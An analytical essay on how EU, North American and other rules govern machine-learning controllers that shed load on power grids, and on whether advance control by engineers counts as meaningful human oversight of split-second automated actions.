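Two months before the change, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set a narrower test, under which a system has a safety function only if it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. None of the draft's several examples from electricity supply trips a line or sheds load by itself. One example that it classes as high-risk is a system that detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns. A tool that warns the control centre of a likely outage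 is not high-risk, partly because a false warning cannot cause an outage. By that reasoning, a controller that opens breakers should be high-risk.

The draft also tells companies to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. A company that keeps ordinary relays behind its learned controller might therefore escape the high-risk duties. But those relays help only if the controller sheds too little load. They cannot stop it from disconnecting customers needlessly, so they should not count as a backup for that failure.

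Another condition in the draft is that a national government has identified the user as a "critical entity". The same system falls outside the rules when any other company uses it, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Governments are likely to identify large grid companies, but not owners of small generators. But hundreds of small generators with similar settings can matter as much as a power station, as Britain found in 2019.

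### Duties that start in December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the group that includes electricity supply, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the amended law reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*. McCann FitzGerald reports the same date from the Commission's draft guidelines. For AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

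Systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must bring theirs into line by 2 August 2030. A private grid company could install a learned controller in November 2027 and run it for years without meeting these duties. It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, the company could replace every weight in the controller's neural network and keep the exemption.

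### Human oversight of a half-second action

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the EU AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The provider, usually the developer, can build oversight measures into the system before selling it, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting.

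This doesn't require a person to approve each action. A load-shedding controller may be in use for years and act for half a second. A company could try to meet the main requirements like this:

| What people must be able to do | Possible arrangement for a load-shedding controller |
|---|---|
| Understand its limits and monitor it | Test reports, a log of its proposals and an alert when its shield intervenes more often |
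| Interpret its output | Tools that replay an event with the original measurements |
| Decide not to use it | A procedure for disarming it in conditions it was not trained for |
| Override or reverse its output | A quick way to reconnect customers |
| Stop it in a safe state | A switch that hands control to ordinary relays |

The runtime shield and its locked limits could also count as measures built in beforehand. For a fast controller, they are the only measures in place during the event.

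The Act requires that people be able to disregard the system's output "in any particular situation", but only "as appropriate and proportionate". On a strict reading, being able to reconnect a customer after 20 minutes is not enough, because it does not undo the outage. But that reading would effectively ban learned devices from any high-risk task faster than human reaction, and the Act's separate list of banned uses does not include fast grid control. The more flexible reading is therefore more convincing, but it leaves open whether human control of this kind is meaningful.

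The requirement for a safe stop is hard to meet because the safe state has to include a working replacement for the controller. If an operator switches off the controller when the frequency is at 48.9 hertz and nothing takes over, the grid may collapse.

The Act's main weakness here is that developers check their own systems. According to the European Parliament and Council, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems among the listed high-risk uses. National authorities supervise compliance for grid AI, but no authority has to approve a grid controller before a company switches it on. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published guidance on this article, the *Human oversight guideline*.

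### North American standards apply to the owner

NERC's standards place duties on the companies that own or operate grid equipment, whatever technology the equipment uses. A utility that replaced a protective relay with a neural network would still have to maintain it, coordinate it with neighbouring companies' equipment and investigate wrong trips.

A learned controller that reads measurements from several substations and chooses which customers to disconnect would probably count as a remedial action scheme. The reliability coordinator would then have to review it before it entered service. This review is a stronger independent check than the AI Act provides, even though NERC's rules for these schemes contain nothing specific to AI.

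Some existing duties make little sense for a neural network. Owners must verify that a relay's settings are as specified. A technician could confirm that a network's weights file matches the approved one, but this would not show how the network responds to a fault. Owners can change a scheme's thresholds without a new review, but need one to change its logic. Retraining changes thousands of numbers, none of which is a threshold in the usual sense, so NERC should treat it as a change of logic.

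The investigation rule has a similar problem. NERC defines a misoperation as a failure to operate "as intended". Engineers can compare a relay's action with its setting, but there may be no written statement of what a learned controller was meant to do in the exact situation it faced. If an owner cannot find the cause of a misoperation, the standard eventually lets it declare that it found none, and neural networks could make such declarations more common.

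NERC's standards on relays, load shedding and remedial action schemes don't cover how a company should choose training data, check a simulator, freeze a version or limit a controller with a shield. NERC's AI work so far is modest. A working group is preparing the short paper on AI tools for relay settings, and the proposed rules for computational loads treat data centres as customers. Neither would govern a learned controller that operates breakers.

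### Official advice on AI in industrial control

The most specific official advice is the December 2025 guidance from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and partners including Canada's. It covers operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies state that "humans are responsible for functional safety", including when they use tools that contain AI. They don't say which humans, but they advise companies to assign roles clearly among developers, suppliers and operators, partly to avoid disputes over liability after an incident.

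The agencies are firmest about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. These models can invent plausible but false information, and they can answer the same question differently each time because developers usually build in some randomness. A utility following this advice would not let one decide which substation to disconnect.

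Advice from a language model is a more difficult case. If the model recommends circuits to disconnect, an operator with 30 minutes can check them against the approved list. An operator with two minutes and hundreds of alarms may simply accept the recommendation, which would then in effect determine the safety decision.

A small neural network in a relay is different, because it normally gives the same output for the same measurements. The agencies note that some modern industrial controllers already run small trained models, for tasks such as detecting anomalies and keeping equipment in a known safe state. But they warn that AI in general may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently, and that problems with active control can escalate before operators notice. Consistent output does not resolve either concern, because a network can make the same mistake every time.

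The guidance advises companies buying equipment to require suppliers to disclose any AI in their products, report signs that it can act inappropriately, and let the operator disable it. South Australia's grid operator could have planned for the turbines' counters if it had received that sort of disclosure about them. However, the guidance is voluntary. The agencies also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office computer systems, and that nobody knows yet whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial control.

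Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, also relies mainly on existing duties. Its May 2025 guidance on ethical AI use in the energy sector advises companies to match their precautions to the risk of each use, but creates no new obligations.

After the 2019 blackout, for example, Ofgem obtained a payment from Hornsea's owner without needing a special rule about control software. The same approach could work for a learned controller, provided someone can test whether it meets the grid's requirements, which may be difficult. In January 2020 Ofgem criticised the system operator for relying too heavily on owners' own evidence, and the evidence for a neural network is harder for an outsider to check.

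### A hospital loses power

Suppose a transmission company buys a load-shedding controller based on machine learning and starts using it in 2028. A local distributor owns the breakers and supplies a list of circuits that should stay connected. During a storm, the controller misreads a brief voltage dip and takes 0.3 seconds to disconnect 120 megawatts of load, including a hospital. The hospital's backup generator fails to start, and a patient is seriously harmed.

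In the EU, if the controller counted as high-risk, the transmission company would have to inform the developer of the incident immediately and keep the controller's logs for at least six months. The developer would have to investigate and report to the national authority, normally within 15 days of learning of the incident, or 10 if someone died.

If the generator had started and nobody had been hurt, the developer would probably not have to report anything. Developers must also report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but a brief outage at one hospital is unlikely to count as one. The authority could therefore miss a warning about a controller in use elsewhere. The hospital also could not demand an explanation under the AI Act, because the Act's right to an explanation excludes critical infrastructure.

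In the United States, the scheme's owner would have 120 days to analyse the operation and would share the results with its reliability coordinator. The developer would have no duty to explain anything to NERC, so the utility would need a contract giving it access to the model, the training records and the developer's engineers.

Either system could penalise companies for breaking their duties, but not simply because the controller made a mistake. Australian courts took the same approach when they fined wind farm owners for unapproved settings.

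| Company | Possible penalty in the EU | Possible penalty in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | AI Act fine for inadequate design, testing or reporting | None from NERC, unless it also owns or operates grid equipment |
| Transmission company | AI Act fine for misusing or failing to monitor the controller; penalties under national energy law | NERC penalty for skipping a review, test or investigation |
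| Distributor | Penalties under national energy law if it broke its duties on load shedding | NERC penalty if it broke a standard that applies to it |

AI Act fines for these breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies. American penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. NERC's rule about keeping critical loads off load-shedding circuits protects loads that the grid needs to operate, such as gas compressors, while a hospital's protection depends more on state rules and the utility's own list of critical loads.

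Compensation for the patient is less certain. The EU's new product liability law treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the patient might be able to claim from the developer without proving negligence. The hospital could not recover its own losses under that law, which compensates only individuals. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which leaves claims based on negligence to national law.

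American law varies by state and can deny claims by people who are not the utility's customers. In *Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985), a tenant who fell on dark stairs during the 1977 blackout sued Con Edison. New York's highest court rejected the claim because the landlord was the customer for the electricity on the stairs, even though another case had already established that the utility was grossly negligent. A hospital patient could face the same obstacle, since the hospital pays for its electricity.

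The companies might also dispute whether the controller made a mistake. If the grid had been close to collapse, the developer could argue that disconnecting one hospital prevented a blackout that would have affected ten. The transmission company could address this argument in advance by stating in the approved design that the controller must never open a circuit on the protected list. Investigators could then check the recording against that rule. If the hospital's circuit was missing from the list, they could ask the distributor why. Otherwise, they could ask the developer and the transmission company why the shield had let the command through.

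## Is control exercised in advance really human oversight?

Under the more flexible reading of the EU's AI Act, a controller may act in half a second with people governing it only beforehand. Whether those people are really in control is a separate question. Most of the research on it concerns weapons, cars and drones, but much of it applies to grids.

The argument that engineers are in control is that they choose the rule at a desk, with time to compare alternatives. They know what the device will do, can change it, and are accountable for the result. An operator who had to approve the same action during the event would have none of these advantages. On the example grid that loses 5% of its power, about three seconds pass before load shedding begins. If reading the message takes one second, the operator has two seconds left to approve the action or let the frequency fall further.

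### What a last-second approval is worth

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested something close to this. Each of 274 volunteers supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Ten seconds after an alarm sounded, the screen showed six possible actions, and the volunteers had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Software greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

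Volunteers with a single option decided faster and prevented more crashes in the first nine rounds, since the software always left the correct action available. But they felt less responsible for the final crash than the others. Having six options instead of two made no measurable difference. Everyone could also reject all the actions offered, but people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting could not save the drone.

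The volunteers had nothing at stake, and the experiment measured how responsible they felt, not how much control they had. It still supports the case against last-second approval, because people performed best when they had nothing left to decide. But a designer could also take the result as a reason to add a second, useless button so that the operator feels responsible. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call such choices pseudo-options and do not count them as control.

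Lack of time does not always rule out control, though. Sterz and colleagues accept that someone who sees a factory robot about to injure a worker and presses the stop button has made a real decision. In that case the danger is visible and the remedy is obvious, but when grid frequency falls, the remedy is seldom as obvious.

### Two accounts of control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, wrote mainly about weapons. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because they think people can control an action from a distance in time if two conditions hold:

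- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If the reasons or the facts were different, it would act differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also to understand that others may hold them responsible for it.

In a split-second emergency, airline pilots normally defer to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Much of their responsibility therefore lies in checking before the flight that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and its designers have a duty to make that check possible.

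Sterz and colleagues focus on the person rather than the machine. They say effective oversight requires someone with the power to affect the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control (the ability to decide on an action and carry it out) and intentions that fit the job. All four are matters of degree, and they leave open how much of each is enough.

Their definition of oversight includes adjusting a system's parameters but excludes engineering decisions as such. Under this definition, an engineer who calculates a relay's zone 1 reach and never revisits the setting has designed the relay but not overseen it. Oversight begins when someone supervises the relay in service and has the authority to change its setting.

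In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) separate real-time oversight, in which people correct individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people recalibrate or retrain the system to prevent future harm. A third layer enforces legal and contractual duties. They argue that effective oversight often needs all three layers. During a half-second grid event, people cannot provide the real-time layer. Advance control is therefore a form of oversight under this scheme, but an incomplete one.

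### A relay, a plan and a learned controller

The table applies both accounts to three devices. It leaves out self-control, which is rarely a problem for engineers who can take days over a decision.

| Test | Distance relay | Load-shedding plan | Learned emergency controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Good for short circuits, poor if heavy load can look like one | Good for a shortage of generation, poor for high voltage | Known only for conditions like those tested |
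| Tracing | Passes if someone keeps the records current | Passes, but several organisations each hold a part | Fails if developer and grid company rely on each other |
| Power to affect the outcome | Before the event | Before the event | Before the event |
| Knowledge | Good, apart from errors in the grid model | Incomplete, because the load on each circuit varies | Good for its fixed limits, weak for its choices within them |
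| Fitting intentions | Owner may put its equipment first | Utility may put convenience before fairness | Developer may want looser limits |

Anyone can read the Sammis–Star relay's rule, but in 2003 the relay still treated heavy load as a distant fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar error in an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background, so it would have misclassified a husky in the snow. A readable rule makes such an error easier to find and correct, but somebody still has to look for it.

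The two accounts can lead to different conclusions. In 1965, Ontario Hydro's operators did not know that a relay would trip their line at 375 megawatts. The company's engineers could have looked up the setting, which may satisfy the tracing condition, since it requires only that someone be in a position to understand. The operators clearly lacked the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require. Their test is more useful here, because the operators could not use a setting they did not know about to keep the flow below 375 megawatts.

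In 2025, Spain's load-shedding plan disconnected customers in response to a shortage of generation, as its designers intended. The shortage was a good reason to disconnect them, but doing so raised a voltage that was already too high, and the plan had no way to take the high voltage into account.

A learned controller could fail in the same way without anyone noticing beforehand. If every training run begins with a short circuit, the controller might learn to shed load only after a sudden dip in voltage and do nothing during a slow voltage collapse. If the test cases also begin with short circuits, it will pass them all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not rule out machine learning for this reason, but they expect people to decide how reliable the system must be for its purpose.

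Tracing is the harder condition for a learned controller to meet. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will decide when to use it, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and expects to answer for its use. A developer and a grid company could easily end up in the same position. To avoid this, the grid company needs at least one person who understands the test results and has the authority to refuse the controller. A runtime shield helps because people can understand the limits it enforces even if they cannot predict the controller's choices. This gives them partial control, which is enough only if they could tolerate every action the shield permits.

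### Unforeseen events and unconsulted customers

Engineers cannot write a rule for an event they have not imagined. In 2003, an automatic scheme in Canada tripped 380 megawatts of generation in response to a surge that looked like the loss of a line. A person might have noticed the difference. This ability to adapt is the best reason to have someone involved during the event, but a person needs time to use it.

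People can also reduce how often a device faces unexpected conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for automated cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians. Grid operators do something similar when they keep the grid within the operating envelope. If the grid leaves it, the device will act in conditions for which nobody chose its response. Whoever left the device in service may still be responsible if they could have known the danger, much as a drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier choice to drink.

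Customers, by contrast, complain that they lose power under a plan they did not choose. The tracking condition does not help them, because it does not specify whose reasons the system should follow. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve bad aims. A plan that always spared the richest suburbs from outages could meet both their conditions. The customers' complaint is therefore about fairness and legitimacy, and better engineering control would not resolve it.

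Longo's *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a report on drone swarms in disaster response, argues that people must be able to contest what such systems do as well as understand it. Customers can hardly contest a list of circuits they have never seen, but utilities have some reason to keep it private, since it could help an attacker find critical sites. A regulator could check the list in confidence. To give customers something specific to challenge, it could also publish the criteria for choosing circuits and how often each district has lost power.

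### Who answers for an old setting?

A manufacturer, an owner, a planning coordinator and an operator may all influence what one device does. According to Sterz and colleagues, two people who each had the power, knowledge and self-control to prevent a harm are both responsible for it. Sharing responsibility in this way is not a problem in itself, but splitting those three conditions between people is, for example when the engineer who understood a setting has retired and the operator on shift has never heard of it.

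*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with AI agents, which keep carrying out an instruction after the person who gave it has moved on. The agent stores the instruction but not the purpose behind it. The paper proposes that every agent have a named owner, a one-line statement of purpose, no more permissions than it needs, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it.

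An owner and a stated purpose would suit protection settings well. An expiry date needs more care, because a relay that stopped protecting its line on that date would be dangerous. The company could instead leave the relay working and lower the permitted flow on the line until an engineer had reviewed the setting. Neglecting the review would then cost the company money but leave the line protected. A learned controller whose approval had expired could hand over to ordinary relays.

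Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the named owner on whether the owner disclosed the evidence and answered warnings, even if a reasonable decision turned out badly. They do not want the owner blamed for an entire organisation's failure.

### Skills that fade

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people who supervise automatic equipment may be unable to take over from it. An experienced operator brings an industrial process to a new level with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the task is hardest. Bainbridge reported a concern that early automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills.

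Monitoring is difficult too. Even a motivated person loses concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which almost nothing happens. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator has no good way to check those decisions as they happen, a task Bainbridge called impossible.

Boredom and frustration can weaken the intentions that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which subject experts had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. Marking tests is very different from running a grid, but the operator of a reliable controller would have even less to do.

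Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them regular simulator practice if that is impractical. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so the training should teach general strategies as well as set responses. The most reliable automation may need the most training, because operators get little practice from real failures.

This is a strong objection to any plan that expects people to take over from a failing controller during an emergency. It is weaker against advance oversight, which depends less on quick manual skill. But engineers can lose skills too. If an AI tool calculates every relay setting, the engineers who approve the results will eventually have little practice calculating them.

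### Blame for the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares some human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They take the blame for a failure they had little control over, and this protects the technology's reputation. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. No instrument showed them its water level directly, so they inferred it from another tank, which was full. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline blamed the accident primarily on human error.

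Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that blaming them drew attention away from the people who designed the control room and the managers who ignored a recurring blockage. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 are a similar case, since they had neither working alarms nor simulator training.

In a more recent example, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim (*Unsafe at any AUC*, 2026).

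In the grid cases where regulators took action over equipment settings or performance, companies paid. An approval button on a learned controller could change this by letting a company blame the operator who pressed it, which is another reason not to install one. An operator who arms a controller in advance could also become a scapegoat, so the company should state beforehand that operators are responsible for following the arming procedure and that the people who approved the controller are responsible for what it does once armed.

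### Why a grid cannot simply stop

Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition of control, people must be able to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop or limit the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". By this standard, someone who can stop a controller only after it has finished acting does not control that action, so control over a fast grid device has to come before the event.

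Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices reach a preset level. People write the rule when they are calm, so nobody has to decide in a panic. A protection setting works the same way in these respects. They add that such rules move human discretion to whoever defines and measures the trigger, rather than removing it. The same is true of a load-shedding threshold at 49 Hz.

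The difference is in what happens next. If an exchange halts for 15 minutes, investors keep their shares and have time to find out what is going on. Some lose money because they cannot sell, but the market can wait. A grid has to balance supply and demand throughout those 15 minutes. Suppose a grid supplying 30,000 megawatts loses 5% of its power. To keep every customer connected while people think, it needs this much energy from batteries or other fast reserves:

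1,500 megawatts × 0.25 hours = 375 megawatt-hours

The reserves must also start within about three seconds. A grid company can create a pause like this only by paying for the equipment in advance and keeping it charged. Without that equipment, the nearest thing to a trading halt is to disconnect customers, which harms them immediately and can make the failure worse, as it did in Spain. A grid that has shut down completely takes hours to restart.

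Bainbridge drew the same distinction. If a process is simple and cheap to shut down, it should shut down automatically. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so a person or a machine has to stabilise it. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that a process should not be built if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

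The grid has to keep running, but operators can switch off a learned controller on a quiet day and leave the work to ordinary relays. The important decision is whether to switch it on. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that letting a system act faster than people can respond gives away control, and that two people should have to agree to it beforehand. For a grid controller, these could be the head of protection, who knows the device, and the head of operations, who knows the conditions it will face.

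Their proposal is untested and concerns the companies that build advanced AI, not power grids. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in what they propose. They use the trading halt and their other historical examples to illustrate principles, not as evidence that the same arrangements will work for AI.

### What operators still do

Operators have the most influence before anything fails, when their choices affect how much time they will have to respond to the next failure. To choose well, they need to have followed the day's events. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator called in only when an alarm sounds will not have that background.

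Operators also arm and disarm automatic schemes. This is a real decision only if they know which conditions a scheme suits and have an alternative for other conditions.

Operators can stop a failing controller only if they notice the failure, and good automatic control can hide it. For example, a controller might hold the voltage steady by connecting one reactor after another until none were left, which is another reason for operators to see their remaining reserves. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, with alarms to supervise other alarms if necessary, but FirstEnergy's alarm system had no such safeguard.

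Operators must also feel free to act on a suspicion. Sterz and colleagues warn that people may avoid overriding a system if they have to file a report afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line and nobody may punish them for it. Grid operators should have the same protection when they switch a learned controller to its fallback in calm conditions, even if it turns out that the controller was working properly.

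After a blackout, people take over most of the work. Operators start power stations that can run without an outside supply, energise the lines in sections and reconnect customers in blocks small enough for the generators to handle. They can usually see the effect of one step before taking the next, and they have to decide which customers need power most urgently. Bainbridge found that people can be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure, so restoration suits them much better than the seconds before a collapse. But few operators will ever restart a whole grid, so they need to rehearse it, including without the screens and software they use every day.
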